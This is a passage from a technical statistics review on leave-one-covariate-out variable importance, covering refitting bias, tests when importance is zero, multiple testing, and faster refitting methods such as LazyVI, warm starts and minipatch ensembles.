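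They then examined how this affects tests of importance, using the test by Williamson and colleagues. They trained one ensemble of 500 trees on 500 cases with the five real inputs and the noise columns, and another without the noise columns. They compared the two ensembles' errors on separate sets of 1,000 test cases. At the 5% level, the noise columns should have tested as important about 5% of the time. With many independent noise columns and a weak signal, the rate was almost 30%. With correlated noise columns, it could exceed 5% even when the signal was stronger.

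The identity for fitted pairs explains this result. The ensemble without the noise columns was further from its best possible predictor than the ensemble with them, so the difference in error was positive even though the population importance was zero. The test's theory assumes that these excess errors are negligible, but they are not for bagged trees with a weak signal. The Clark–West correction would make the difference larger, because it can only raise the variable's score.

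The 30% figure is an extreme case because the test removed a large group of noise columns at once. LOCO removes one variable at a time, and a single column has much less influence on an ensemble. Mentch and Zhou also warn against reading much into the exact rates. However, they used different test cases for the two ensembles, and a more powerful test, such as one that compares errors on the same cases, would detect the improvement more often.

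They do not conclude that the test is wrong, since the noise columns did improve the predictions. The mistake is to infer from this that the columns contain information about the outcome. They say a scientist usually wants to know whether a variable is "essential", meaning that it improves the model more than a random substitute would.

### Giving both models the same number of inputs

That idea suggests replacing the variable with a meaningless copy and refitting, so that both models have k inputs. Hooker and Mentch describe two versions. In "permute-and-relearn", the analyst shuffles the variable in the training data and trains a new model. In "condition-and-relearn", the analyst instead draws each training value at random given the other inputs, as in conditional permutation, before training. In both versions, the new model predicts the original test cases, so it never has to extrapolate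 to impossible combinations of inputs. In a 2016 paper, Hooker and Mentch had chosen shuffling over deletion so that both random forests would have the same complexity.

For least squares, a model refitted with a fresh, independent copy of the input has k inputs and noise variance s² + θ, so its expected test error is (s² + θ)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1). Subtracting the full model's error leaves θ(n − 1)/(n − k − 1), which is zero for a null variable. A copy drawn conditional on the other inputs gives the same result. Neither copy doubles the score the way random values do in a fixed model, because refitting gives the copy a coefficient close to zero.

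The table compares the average scores under least squares. The last column gives the formulas' values for X₁ in the running example, with only 10 training cases so that the differences are visible. The population importance of X₁ in that example is 0.36.

| Comparison | Average score | Null variable | X₁, 10 training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit without the variable | (n − 1)/(n − k) × (θ − s²/(n − k − 1)) | Below zero | 0.24 |
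| Half the Clark–West difference | (n − 1)/(n − k) × θ | Zero | 0.41 |
| Refit with a random copy | (n − 1)/(n − k − 1) × θ | Zero | 0.46 |

Equalising the number of inputs therefore removes the bias for null variables but inflates the scores of the others. With 100 cases and 50 inputs, the inflation factor is 2.02, so the copy method roughly doubles every score on average. The comparison is also slightly odd, because a hospital that stops measuring a biomarker will not replace it with random numbers. The model with the copy is therefore worse than the one the hospital would use.

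With plenty of data, the choice hardly matters. In *Assessing agreement between permutation and dropout variable importance methods*, Bladen and Cutler (2024) refitted linear regressions and random forests after either shuffling a variable or setting all its training values to zero. In each simulation, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 to 1.00 across the variables. With 1,000 training cases and at most 12 inputs, the least-squares handicap is only about 0.001s², too small to make the scores differ much. A correlation also would not reveal a handicap that lowered all the scores equally.

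For trees, the copy needs the same distribution as the original, including its correlation with the other inputs. When Mentch and Zhou replaced their noise columns with new ones from exactly the same distribution, the original columns tested as important about 5% of the time, which is the correct rate. When they instead took noise columns that had a correlation of 0.7 with a real input and replaced them with independent ones, the originals tested as important very often except at the weakest signals, and more often when there were more columns.

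This is likely because a tree that splits on a correlated noise column still picks up some of the real input's signal, while a split on an independent column picks up none. Shuffling makes a correlated variable independent, so permute-and-relearn has the same weakness. It gives both models the same number of inputs, but the two sets may not be equally useful to the algorithm.

Drawing the copies conditional on the other inputs avoids this, but it requires the same conditional distributions as the random draws for a fixed model. Mentch and Zhou see some promise in knockoffs, and Borgonovo and colleagues have since proposed transforming the inputs to a normal scale before generating knockoffs.

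Using copies can also require more computation. Because the result depends on which shuffle is used, an analyst with 100 inputs may want to average over ten shuffles of each input, which takes 1,000 refits instead of 100. Conditional copies require a model of each variable given the others, which adds 100 fits.

### Retuning the reduced model

The models' settings can also make the comparison unfair. If the analyst chooses the strength of a penalty for the full model and reuses it for the reduced model, as Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did, that strength may not be the best one for the reduced model.

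In one example that can be calculated exactly, there are 152 training cases and 51 independent standard normal inputs. One input has a coefficient of 3, the squared coefficients of the other 50 sum to 1, and the noise variance is 1. The procedure fits a least-squares regression and then multiplies the 50 weak coefficient estimates by a common factor to reduce overfitting. The best factor for the full model is 2/3. Removing the strong input raises the noise variance from 1 to 10, which makes the weak coefficient estimates so uncertain that the best factor falls to about 1/6.

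The population importance of the strong input is 9. The expected LOCO importance is 9.5 if the analyst retunes the factor for the reduced model. If the analyst keeps the factor at 2/3, the reduced model overfits and the expected importance rises to 11.0, an increase of 1.5 that comes only from the choice of factor.

Reusing the full model's settings can also make a null variable look important. Suppose the noise columns in the ridge example already provide all the shrinkage the full model needs, so tuning sets its explicit penalty to zero. A reduced model that drops those columns but keeps the zero penalty has no shrinkage and predicts worse. Retuning solves this problem because ridge regression with penalty λ makes almost the same predictions as the model with many noise columns. But in Mentch and Zhou's simulations with the weakest signals, tuning the number of inputs that a random forest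 considers at each split was not enough to match augmented bagging. Retuning helps only if the analyst can tune the kind of shrinkage that the extra columns provided.

Tuning a reduced model by trying 20 settings with five-fold cross-validation takes 100 fits, plus one more to train the final model. For 100 variables, this means 10,100 fits instead of the 100 needed without tuning. Searching only a few settings near the full model's choice takes fewer fits, but it may miss a large change such as the one from 2/3 to 1/6.

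Retuning can also add noise, because cross-validation may pick a different setting by chance. The lasso gives the clearest case for keeping the settings fixed. If it sets a variable's coefficient to zero in the full model, refitting without that variable at the same penalty gives exactly the same predictions, so the variable's importance is zero. If retuning changes the penalty by chance, the other coefficients will change too, and the difference in error will reflect the new penalty rather than the missing variable.

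## Can the comparison show that a variable adds nothing?

Removing the estimation penalty centres a null variable's score on zero, but a test must also account for how much the score varies by chance. The usual standard error estimates this variation poorly for null variables.

No finite data set can prove that a variable's population importance is exactly zero. An analyst can only test whether the data rule out zero, or put an upper limit on the importance. Both require assumptions to get an interval that is valid when the true value is zero. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) draws on a theorem by Shah and Peters, which shows that for continuous data, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at 5% for every possible null relationship detects any real one at most 5% of the time. Practical tests therefore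 restrict the relationships they allow for, usually by assuming that the training procedure can learn them well enough.

### Why the interval breaks down at zero

If a variable is null, the best predictors with and without it are the same, so the difference in their prediction errors is zero in every test case. With fitted models, the differences and their spread come entirely from estimation error.

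The smallest example comes from Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*. There are no inputs, the reduced model always predicts 0, and the full model predicts the training average, a. Suppose that the outcome is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference in squared error on a test case is then

y² − (y − a)² = 2ay − a².

With m test cases, the average difference divided by its standard error is

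Z − |a|√m/2,

where Z is approximately standard normal. The second term is the full model's handicap. It does not fade as the data grow, because a is typically about 1/√n with n training cases. If the training and test sets are equally large, the ratio averages −0.4. A nominal 5% test for a positive importance then rejects only 2.4% of the time, and a nominal 95% interval contains zero 92% of the time.

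The damage is mild here because an average is easy to learn. Suppose instead that one model is nearly perfect and the other's predictions are off by δ (in root mean square). The difference in error then has a bias of δ² and a standard error of about 2δ/√m, so the bias is δ√m/2 standard errors. If the variable matters, the standard error does not shrink with δ, and the bias becomes negligible relative to it as long as δ falls faster than n^(−1/4). If the variable has zero importance, δ would have to fall faster than n^(−1/2), which even a correctly specified regression does not achieve.

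With 10,000 test cases and a δ of 0.046, the bias is 2.3 standard errors. The test almost never rejects if the full model is the inaccurate one, but if the reduced model is inaccurate, it rejects about 75% of the time even though the variable is null.

In simulations, the comparison can reject too rarely or too often when the variables add nothing. Chen and colleagues tested a pair of null variables at the 5% level with 500 cases and a numerical outcome. The ordinary cross-fitted comparison rejected in 0.1% of samples with linear regression on five inputs, and in 16.7% with the lasso on 1,000 inputs. More data can make the problem worse. In Dai, Shen and Pan's *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* (2021), the false-positive rate with neural networks rose from 8.3% with 2,000 cases to 19.3% with 10,000. McCracken's distributions solve the problem for nested forecasting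 regressions, but they do not cover neural networks.

### Putting the variance back

Williamson and colleagues restore the normal approximation by measuring the two models' errors on separate halves of the test data. The noise in the two averages no longer cancels, so their difference has a stable variance even when the models are identical.

The running example shows the price. With the best predictors and the same n test cases for both models, the variance of the estimated importance of X₁ is 1.70/n. The squared errors themselves have variances of 2 for the full model and 2 × 1.36² = 3.70 for the reduced one. With n/2 cases for each, the variance of the difference is

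(2 + 3.70)/(n/2) = 11.4/n,

or 6.7 times as large. Halving the number of cases accounts for a factor of 2, and losing the pairing for the remaining 3.35. In Chen and colleagues' four settings, this method's false-positive rate was between 3.9% and 6.2%.

Dai and colleagues independently developed a similar two-split test, along with a one-split test that keeps the pairing. The one-split test adds an independent random number to each case's difference in loss, which keeps the variance above zero. The test requires the difference between the models' excess errors to shrink quickly enough relative to the number of test cases. One of their splitting rules therefore reserves only 1,664 out of 100,000 cases for testing.

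The procedure chooses the amount of noise by shuffling the variables under test, which makes them irrelevant, and training both models on the shuffled data. It then finds the smallest amount that keeps the estimated false-positive rate at 5%. This usually takes two or three rounds of training. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the group under test mixed relevant and irrelevant inputs. The one-split test missed the group in 11% of samples, and the two-split test missed it in 81%. Both kept false positives at or below 5%.

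But even with the added noise, the false positive rate in Chen and colleagues' simulations reached 35% for 1,000 inputs and a numerical outcome. The p-value also depends on the random numbers, so two analysts with the same data and models can reach different conclusions.

Chen and colleagues' method, Zipper, lets the two sets of test cases overlap. With 500 cases, their rule evaluates both models on 400 shared cases, the full model on another 50 and the reduced model on the remaining 50. The unshared cases supply the variance that the normal approximation requires, while the shared cases keep most of the benefit of pairing. The rule limits the overlap to 90% of each model's test cases because the original problem returns as the overlap approaches 100%. False-positive rates were between 3.7% and 5.6%, and power was substantially higher than when the two models were tested on separate halves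 of the cases.

Verdinelli and Wasserman keep the ordinary comparison and widen its interval by s/√n on each side, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. This adds no randomness, but the rule depends on the outcome's units. Recording the outcome in units a tenth as large makes the importance 100 times larger but the extra width only ten times larger.

The table compares the methods in the running example, treating the best predictors as known. The null variable is X₁ with a coefficient of 0. The last column gives the number of test cases needed for a one-sided 5% test to have a 50% chance of detecting X₁ when its coefficient is 0.05, which corresponds to an importance of 0.0009.

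| Comparison of losses | 95% margin for X₁, 1,000 cases | 95% margin for a null variable, 1,000 cases | Cases to detect an importance of 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases | ±0.08 | Not valid | Not valid |
| Separate halves | ±0.21 | ±0.18 | 27 million |
| Same cases, added noise with standard deviation 1 | ±0.10 | ±0.06 | 3.4 million |
| 90% overlap | ±0.09 | ±0.04 | 1.5 million |
| Same cases, widened interval | ±0.15 | ±0.04 | 2.9 million |

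With 1,000 cases, an analyst using separate halves can typically say only that a null variable's importance is below about 0.18, or 18% of the noise variance. Using overlapping cases lowers this limit to about 0.04.

All four remedies are weak at detecting small effects. By comparison, the F-test needs about 4,300 cases for a 50% chance of detecting the same coefficient of 0.05. Lundborg and colleagues explain that with separate halves, each model's error is known only to within about 1/√n, so the comparison cannot detect an importance much smaller than that. The best tests in a linear model can detect an importance of order 1/n. The other remedies add uncertainty of the same order as separate halves, unless the analyst reduces the noise or increases the overlap as the sample grows. Verdinelli and Wasserman call their own proposal and the two that preceded it ad hoc. They knew of no interval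 that is valid everywhere and also has the ideal length both at zero and away from it.

### Tests that change the statistic

In the example without inputs, the vanishing variance causes no problem once the handicap is removed. Half of Clark and West's corrected difference is ay, where y is the reduced model's error and a is the difference between the two predictions. Both the average of ay and its standard error contain the factor a, so its size cancels and the ratio is approximately standard normal.

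The projected covariance measure of Lundborg and colleagues uses this cancellation and works with any algorithm. The analyst fits a full model on one half of the data, then predicts that model's output from the inputs other than the variable. The difference between the output and this prediction estimates what the variable contributes in each case. The analyst then runs the residual covariance test on the other half, using the estimated contribution in place of the variable itself. The test is one-sided because the covariance should be positive if the estimated contribution is real.

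This makes symmetric effects detectable. In the earlier example Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise, a good full model fits the curve, and the covariance between the estimated contribution and the outcome equals the population importance of 1.18 instead of zero. For linear effects, the test is nearly as sensitive as the F-test. It needs about 6,500 cases for a 50% chance of detecting the coefficient of 0.05.

The false-positive guarantee depends mainly on the two regressions in the second half, which predict the outcome and the estimated contribution from the other inputs. The product of their mean squared errors, with the second error scaled by the variance that regression leaves unexplained, must shrink faster than 1/n. One regression can therefore converge slowly if the other converges quickly. A poor full model mainly reduces power, since the estimated contribution only has to be positively correlated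 with the true one.

The recommended version also estimates how the noise variance changes with the inputs, which brings the total to five regressions. Two of the five can be reused for every variable, so testing 100 inputs takes 302 fits, compared with 101 for LOCO. Different random splits can give different answers, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging the statistic over several. Ten splits take 3,020 fits.

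#### Randomization and semi-knockoffs

The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the normal approximation. The analyst draws many copies of the variable from its distribution given the other inputs, computes an importance score for each, and counts how many score at least as high as the original. If the variable and the outcome are independent given the other inputs, the original is like another draw, so the p-value is valid at any sample size. But the analyst must know that conditional distribution. The null hypothesis is also stricter than zero importance under squared error, because a variable that changes only the spread of the outcome has zero importance but still violates the null.

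In its original form, the test refits the model for every copy, so 999 copies of each of 100 variables require 99,900 refits. Katsevich and Ramdas proposed a faster version, the LOCO conditional randomization test, which fits the outcome to the other inputs once per variable and reuses that fit for all the copies. They developed the idea further with Liu and Janson in the distilled conditional randomization test of 2022. According to *Semi-knockoffs*, the only step that takes much computation for each variable is regressing the outcome on the other inputs, after which the analyst tests whether the variable explains what is left over. That regression can remove the signal the test is looking for. When a null input was strongly correlated with the only relevant one, the regression removed most of the relevant input's effect, and the distilled test had low power.

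Semi-knockoffs, proposed in January 2026, need neither refits of the outcome model nor held-out data. For each variable, the analyst fits one regression that predicts it from the other inputs and another that also uses the outcome. The analyst then adds shuffled residuals to each set of predictions to create two artificial versions of the variable. If the variable is null, the outcome does not help predict it, so the model's losses on the two versions have the same distribution. A sign test or Wilcoxon test compares these losses. With 100 inputs, the analyst fits one outcome model and 200 auxiliary regressions, which can be linear.

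The paper proves that the p-values are valid at any sample size if both regressions are known exactly. When the regressions are estimated, it proves under regularity conditions that the two loss distributions converge for a null variable, but only conjectures that the signs of the loss differences behave as they should.

In its simulations with 300 cases and 50 inputs, the semi-knockoff test controlled false positives and found more relevant variables than most alternatives. LOCO with separate test data produced too many false positives when the model was a set of boosted trees. LOCO with a widened interval found few relevant variables.

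Semi-knockoffs have the same weakness as the residual covariance test. If Y = X² + noise and X is symmetric around zero, Y depends on the size of X but not its sign, so the average of X given Y is always zero. The two artificial versions then have the same distribution, so the test cannot detect X however much it matters. The paper acknowledges that simple regressions may miss richer relationships.

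### Testing many variables at once

Testing 100 null variables at the 5% level produces five false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction tests each variable at 5%/100, or 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even if the tests are dependent. The cut-off for a one-sided normal test rises from 1.645 to 3.29, so a 50% chance of detecting a given effect requires four times as many cases. A randomization test would need at least 1,999 copies of each variable, because its smallest possible p-value with B copies is 1/(B + 1).

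Nonsignificant results for each of several variables do not justify dropping them all. Dai and colleagues tested how important different regions of the face are for recognizing expressions, using 11,709 photographs. Neither the left eye (p = 0.16) nor the right eye (p = 0.36) was significant, but both eyes together were (p = 0.006). The two eyes probably provide much of the same information.

Analysts who screen many variables often accept a few mistakes and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of null variables among those selected. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this from a list of p-values, but *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (October 2026) explains why LOCO p-values are a poor input. If the analyst uses the same separate halves for every variable, all the null variables get almost the same score, which is the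 average loss on one half minus the average loss on the other. When one half happens to have harder cases, nearly all the null variables can look important at once.

The paper's remedy is to draw new random halves for each variable, which makes the scores of null variables almost uncorrelated. These scores are also roughly symmetric around zero, so the number of scores below −t estimates how many null variables score above t. If 20 variables score above t and two score below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries is 2/20, or 10%. The analyst chooses the lowest t that keeps this share under the target.

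To save computing, the method replaces each variable with its mean instead of refitting, so its scores are mean-substitution scores rather than LOCO scores. With five folds and 100 inputs, it fits five models, whereas cross-fitted LOCO fits 505. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and it requires the fitted model to approach the best predictor quickly enough.

#### Estimates for the variables that came out on top

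Selecting variables by their estimated importance also biases the selected estimates upward. Suppose 20 variables all have an importance of 0.10, and their estimates are independent and normal with a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate averages 0.19, and its ordinary 95% interval contains the true value only 60% of the time. Selecting variables on one half of the data and estimating their importance on the other avoids this bias but makes the selection less reliable.

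Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, use all the data both to select the winners and to compute their intervals, and add a little randomness to the selection. Each possible set of k winners has a selection probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). A set's score can be the sum of its members' estimated importances. At a low temperature, the highest-scoring set is nearly always selected. The analyst decides how much selection quality to give up, and a formula converts this into a temperature. Because the selection probabilities are known exactly, the analyst can correct each winner's interval for its selection.

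The resulting intervals have the stated coverage among data sets in which those particular variables are selected. In a simulation with normally distributed scores, the method achieved this coverage and selected variables almost as well as the ordinary top-k rule. The intervals from an older method with the same guarantee were 496% longer. Another method's intervals covered the true values often enough on average over all possible selections, but not for the variables actually selected.

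The theory requires the scores to be approximately normal, but LOCO scores computed on the same test cases are not when importance is zero. An analyst who expects null variables among the winners therefore first needs to restore the normal approximation, for example by using partly overlapping test cases.

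## What refitting costs and how the cost can be cut

A valid interval or test for each variable requires a reduced model fitted without that variable, so LOCO with p variables takes p + 1 fits, including the full model. Cross-fitting, repeated runs and tuning each multiply that number. Training the models usually takes far more computation than comparing their errors.

Suppose an analyst wants LOCO scores for a boosted-tree model with 50 inputs, and one fit takes a minute. Tuning over ten settings with five-fold cross-validation takes 50 fits. If the reduced models reuse the full model's settings, the total is 50 + 51 = 101 fits, or less than two hours. Retuning every model takes 51 × 51 = 2,601 fits. Doing this in each of five cross-fitting folds takes 13,005 fits, or nine days, and repeating everything with three random seeds takes 27 days.

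Much of this computation comes from tuning, cross-fitting and repetition, which would take 765 fits for the full model even without LOCO. LOCO multiplies that by 51. The refits don't depend on each other, so 51 computers could finish the 27 days of work in about 13 hours. A hospital thinking of dropping a single biomarker needs only two models, and least squares needs no refits because one regression contains every comparison. The number of refits is a serious obstacle mainly when the analyst wants to rank many variables and the model is slow to train.

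Several newer methods keep LOCO's comparison and obtain the reduced models without training each from scratch, whereas ghost variables don't lower the number of fits.

### Correcting a trained network

Removing one of many inputs should change a good neural network only slightly, so the reduced network's parameters are probably close to the full network's. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*. Their method, LazyVI, calculates a correction to the full network instead of training a new one.

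The analyst first replaces the variable with its average in every training case and runs the full network on the altered data. This is mean substitution, and it leaves an error eᵢ on case i. The next step is to compute the gradient Φᵢ for each case, a list of numbers showing how much the prediction would change if each of the network's parameters rose slightly. If the analyst changes the parameters by a small amount ω, the prediction for case i changes by approximately ω·Φᵢ, the sum of each parameter's change times its gradient. The network is now approximately linear in ω, and a ridge regression of the errors on the gradients finds the best correction:

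ω = the value that minimizes Σ (eᵢ − ω·Φᵢ)² + λ‖ω‖².

The penalty λ, which the analyst chooses by cross-validation, keeps the correction ω small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Adding ω to the full network's parameters gives the reduced network. The importance score is the reduced network's error on separate test cases, again with the variable set to its average, minus the full network's error.

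Too strong a penalty makes a variable look more important than it is, as the running example shows. The full model is X₁ + X₂, and replacing X₁ with 0 leaves the prediction X₂. Only the coefficient of X₂ can still affect the prediction, and the prediction's gradient with respect to it is X₂. With n training cases, the ridge regression raises this coefficient by about 0.8n/(n + λ). With no penalty, the coefficient becomes 1.8, exactly as in refitting, and the importance is 0.36. With an enormous penalty, the coefficient stays at 1 and the importance is 1, as in mean substitution. If λ equals n, the coefficient rises only to 1.4 and the importance is 0.52.

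Gao and colleagues prove that if λ grows in proportion to √n, the corrected network differs from the best reduced predictor by an amount of order n^(−1/4), and the error in the importance score is of order n^(−1/2). In the example, a penalty of √n with 100 cases gives an importance of 0.365. (The proof adds up the squared errors, as in the formula above, although the paper's own formula averages them.)

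They conclude that the usual confidence interval is valid, but this requires a convergence rate faster than n^(−1/4). Evidence for the interval's coverage therefore comes mostly from the simulations.

The theorem also requires a network of width at least order √n and noise without extreme values. The gradients must be able to represent the correction the network needs. One condition meant to ensure this is that the needed correction times the gradient, summed over the cases, does not grow with n. In the running example, the needed correction is 0.8X₂ and the gradient is X₂, so the sum is about 0.8n and the condition fails. The method still gives the right answer, which suggests that it works in more cases than the theorem covers.

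Gao and colleagues' simulations used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. With a linear outcome and two correlated inputs, LazyVI's estimates followed the true importance as the correlation rose, while those from mean substitution did not. At a correlation of 0.9, an input with a coefficient of 1.5 has a true importance of 0.43, but mean substitution gives 2.25. Starting the correction from random parameters instead of the trained ones made the estimates much less accurate. Wider networks gave intervals with better coverage but took longer.

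The time saved varied considerably:

| Task | LazyVI | Refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Importance with a yes-or-no outcome, 4 inputs and 1,000 cases | 0.6 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Error after removing groups of 220 sea temperatures | 1.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Shapley values for 100 inputs, 500 training cases | 50 seconds | 273 seconds |

Shapley values average a variable's contribution over many subsets of the other inputs, so they require many more reduced models than LOCO. In the simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, both methods' 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

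Gao and colleagues also predicted winter rainfall in the south-western United States from ten indices of ocean temperature, using simulated climate data. Two of the indices, Niño 3 and Niño 3.4, cover overlapping parts of the Pacific and are strongly correlated. Mean substitution greatly overestimated the importance of both compared with refitting, while LazyVI's estimates were close to those from refitting.

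### Training briefly from the full model

The analyst can also continue training instead of solving for the correction. Gao and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, taking a single training step from the full network's parameters on the altered images. This took a fifth as long as full retraining and gave nearly the same accuracy, but they had no theory to explain when it would work.

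In *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, Sun and Raskutti (2024) supplied some of that theory and extended the approach to boosted trees. They train the full model on three quarters of the cases and then replace the variable with its average. They split the training cases again, continue training on three quarters of them, and check the loss on the rest after every pass, stopping when it hasn't improved for a set number of passes. They compute the importance score on the cases left out at the beginning. For boosted trees, the method keeps the existing trees and adds new ones that correct the errors on the altered data.

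In the running example, suppose each step moves the coefficient of X₂ a tenth of the remaining distance from 1 to 1.8. The importance of X₁ is 1 before the first step, 0.44 after ten steps and 0.361 after 30. Stopping early, much like LazyVI's penalty, limits how far the parameters move. This prevents overfitting but exaggerates the importance if training ends too soon.

Training of the reduced model may stop too soon because the cases used to decide when to stop were part of the full model's training data. If the full model has overfitted these cases, the loss on them starts out artificially low and may not improve even while the reduced model is getting better on new cases. Keeping them out of the full model's training would avoid the problem but leave a smaller training set.

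Sun and Raskutti prove that, for wide networks and a particular kind of boosted trees, the squared distance from the best reduced predictor shrinks at a rate of N^(−1/2) or faster, where N is the number of training cases. Their theoretical stopping time depends on the best predictor and the noise level, which are both unknown, so in practice the analyst has to use the held-out loss to decide when to stop.

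They obtain a normal confidence interval only for networks. For networks with a standard activation function (ReLU), no intercept terms and inputs scaled to length one, the squared distance shrinks at the rate N^(−p/(p+1)) with p inputs. With nine inputs, the rate is N^(−0.9), which is more than fast enough for the interval as long as the importance is above zero. The bound for boosted trees holds only with a probability that does not approach one as the data grow, so it cannot be used to build a normal confidence interval.

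The theory for trees is also far from ordinary practice. It concerns the average prediction over the algorithm's randomness and requires a lot of noise in the choice of splits. A setting called random strength controls this noise. For predictions on new cases, it must be at least N^(15/4), where N is the number of training cases. With 3,750 training cases, that is about 25 trillion, which makes the algorithm choose its splits almost at random. The experiments used a random strength of 10,000.

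The method nevertheless worked well in those experiments. On 5,000 cases with correlated inputs and a linear outcome, its estimates were close to the true importance for both networks and boosted trees, while mean substitution overestimated importance, and by more as the correlation rose. The networks' 95% intervals contained the true importance close to 95% of the time when it was above zero, but much less often when it was zero. The trees' intervals had reasonable coverage at low correlations but not at high ones.

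With 100 inputs and 5,000 cases, the warm start was faster than refitting and more accurate than mean substitution. LazyVI was about as accurate as the warm start but much slower, because choosing its penalty requires solving the ridge regression many times. The number of operations in a standard solution grows with the cube of the number of cases, so five times as many cases require about 125 times as many operations. LazyVI's advantage in the earlier simulations therefore depended partly on their small samples.

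Sun and Raskutti give exact times only for Shapley values, with ten inputs. Neural networks took 2.98 hours with a warm start and 5.44 hours with refitting, while boosted trees took 57 seconds with a warm start and 154 seconds with refitting. Even with a warm start, the work grows with the number of variables because each one needs its own round of training.

LazyVI and the warm start both replace the removed input with a constant, so the network stays the same size and each training step takes as much computation as before. The constant carries no information about the outcome. Its weights only shift the units of the first layer, as intercept terms do, so the reduced network is still a special case of the full one. The refitted models used for comparison in both papers also keep the constant, so the experiments test whether a shortcut matches full training on the same altered data. Full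 training on that data should give results close to those from deleting the column when the network has intercept terms.

### An ensemble that already contains the reduced models

Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, avoid refitting with a method called LOCO-MP. They train many small models, each on a minipatch, which is a random subset of the cases and a random subset of the variables. Any regression algorithm can serve as the small model, and the full model is the average of all the small models. To get the reduced model for a variable, the analyst averages only the small models trained without it.

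Suppose there are 100 inputs and 10,000 minipatches, each with half of the cases and ten of the inputs. About 5,000 of the small models were trained without a given case, so the average of their predictions is a fair prediction for it. About 4,500 of those were also trained without a given variable, and the average of their predictions is the reduced model's prediction. The difference in squared error between the two averages is that case's contribution to the variable's importance score. Repeating this for every case gives the usual interval without held-out data.

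The differences are not independent, because the same small models predict many cases. According to Zhao and Williamson, the interval is valid in large samples if no single minipatch has too much influence, the differences between the small models' predictions are bounded, and the number of minipatches grows quickly enough.

*iLOCO* (2025) uses the same ensemble to measure interactions between two variables. It averages the small models trained on neither variable, in addition to those that lack one or the other. This requires no more fits, whereas ordinary refitting with 100 inputs would take another 4,950, one for each pair.

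These scores take almost no extra computation once the ensemble exists, but training the ensemble can take longer than LOCO with a single split if the minipatches are large. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, suggest a rule for the number of minipatches. In the example above it gives 10,000, enough for each pair of variables to appear together about 50 times among the models that did not see a given case. If training time is proportional to the number of cases times the number of inputs, each small model takes a twentieth of the time of a full fit, and the whole ensemble takes as long as 500 full fits. LOCO with a single split needs only 101. With a tenth of the cases in each minipatch, the rule gives 5,556 small models, which together take as long as 56 full fits.

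The drawback of small minipatches is that they can shrink an input's importance score. Suppose an input is independent of the others and has a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1, so its population importance is 1. If a tenth of the small models include it and estimate its coefficient perfectly, its coefficient in the averaged model is only 0.1. The averaged model leaves 0.9² = 0.81 of the input's variance unexplained, and the reduced model leaves all of it unexplained, so the importance score is 0.19. This score correctly describes the ensemble, but it is a poor measure of how much the input could contribute to a better model.

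The ensemble may also predict poorly when few inputs matter. If five of 500 inputs are relevant and each small model uses 12% of the inputs, more than half of the small models use no relevant input.

#### Sampling the promising variables more often

Liu and Zheng's method, LAMPS, addresses this by training the ensemble in several rounds. The first round samples all variables equally often and computes their LOCO scores. Later rounds sample each variable roughly in proportion to its latest score, up to a maximum probability, which Liu and Zheng set to 0.8. LAMPS selects the variables whose final probability is above half the maximum.

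In one of Liu and Zheng's simulations, with 200 cases and 500 inputs, LOCO with a split sample and the lasso could hardly distinguish half of the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones. Ordinary minipatches separated them better, and a few rounds of adaptive sampling improved the separation further. Liu and Zheng prove that LAMPS can find exactly the right variables, but their main results assume that the inputs are independent and that the small models are accurate enough on average.

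*LOCO-AdaMP*, published in September 2026, uses the final ensemble for prediction and computes confidence intervals for its LOCO scores. With 200 cases, adaptive sampling greatly improved predictions for both 50 and 500 inputs, especially for 500. The adaptive ensemble also predicted better than the same algorithm trained once on all the data. Its confidence intervals were more informative than those from a split sample or from ordinary minipatches.

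Adaptive sampling changes the scores as well as the predictions. If the independent input in the earlier example reaches the maximum probability of 0.8, its score rises from 0.19 to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. In the paper's simulations, the strongest variable's score grew from round to round, while an irrelevant variable's stayed low.

The proof that the intervals are valid has to account for each round's scores depending on all the cases, including those later used for testing. Among other things, it requires the number of cases to be much larger than m^(8(T−1)) multiplied by further terms, where m is the number of variables per minipatch and T is the number of rounds. This condition is mild for one round, but with five rounds and ten variables per minipatch the factor is 10³², so the theorem doesn't apply at any realistic sample size. The case for the adaptive intervals therefore rests on the simulations,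 in which they had valid coverage.

The reduced model in this method keeps the sampling probabilities that the algorithm learned with all the variables present. Rerunning the whole procedure without the removed variable could give different probabilities. A correlated substitute that the algorithm had rarely sampled might then appear much more often, which would reduce the loss from removing the variable. This is the same choice as whether to retune a reduced model. *LOCO-AdaMP* keeps the old probabilities to explain the ensemble that the analyst has trained, but someone deciding whether to stop collecting the variable would want the new ones.

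Both minipatch methods measure a variable's importance only in the ensemble they build. An analyst who has already trained a large neural network on all the inputs cannot use them to measure a variable's contribution to that network. Zhao and Williamson point out that the target of LOCO-MP depends on the algorithm for the small models, the sizes of the minipatches and other settings. Two analysts with the same data can therefore get different scores, both correct for their own ensembles.

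### Deleting a column from the context

Tabular foundation models change what "refitting" means, because they can use new data without changing their parameters. TabPFN, the best known of them, is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on a vast number of artificial data sets. The analyst gives it the labelled cases as context, together with the new cases, and it returns predictions for the new ones. *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation of the model for statisticians, interprets this as approximate Bayesian inference, in which the network predicts roughly what someone with prior beliefs about how such data arise would expect after seeing the data. TabPFN's developers reported that it outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on data sets with up to 10,000 cases.

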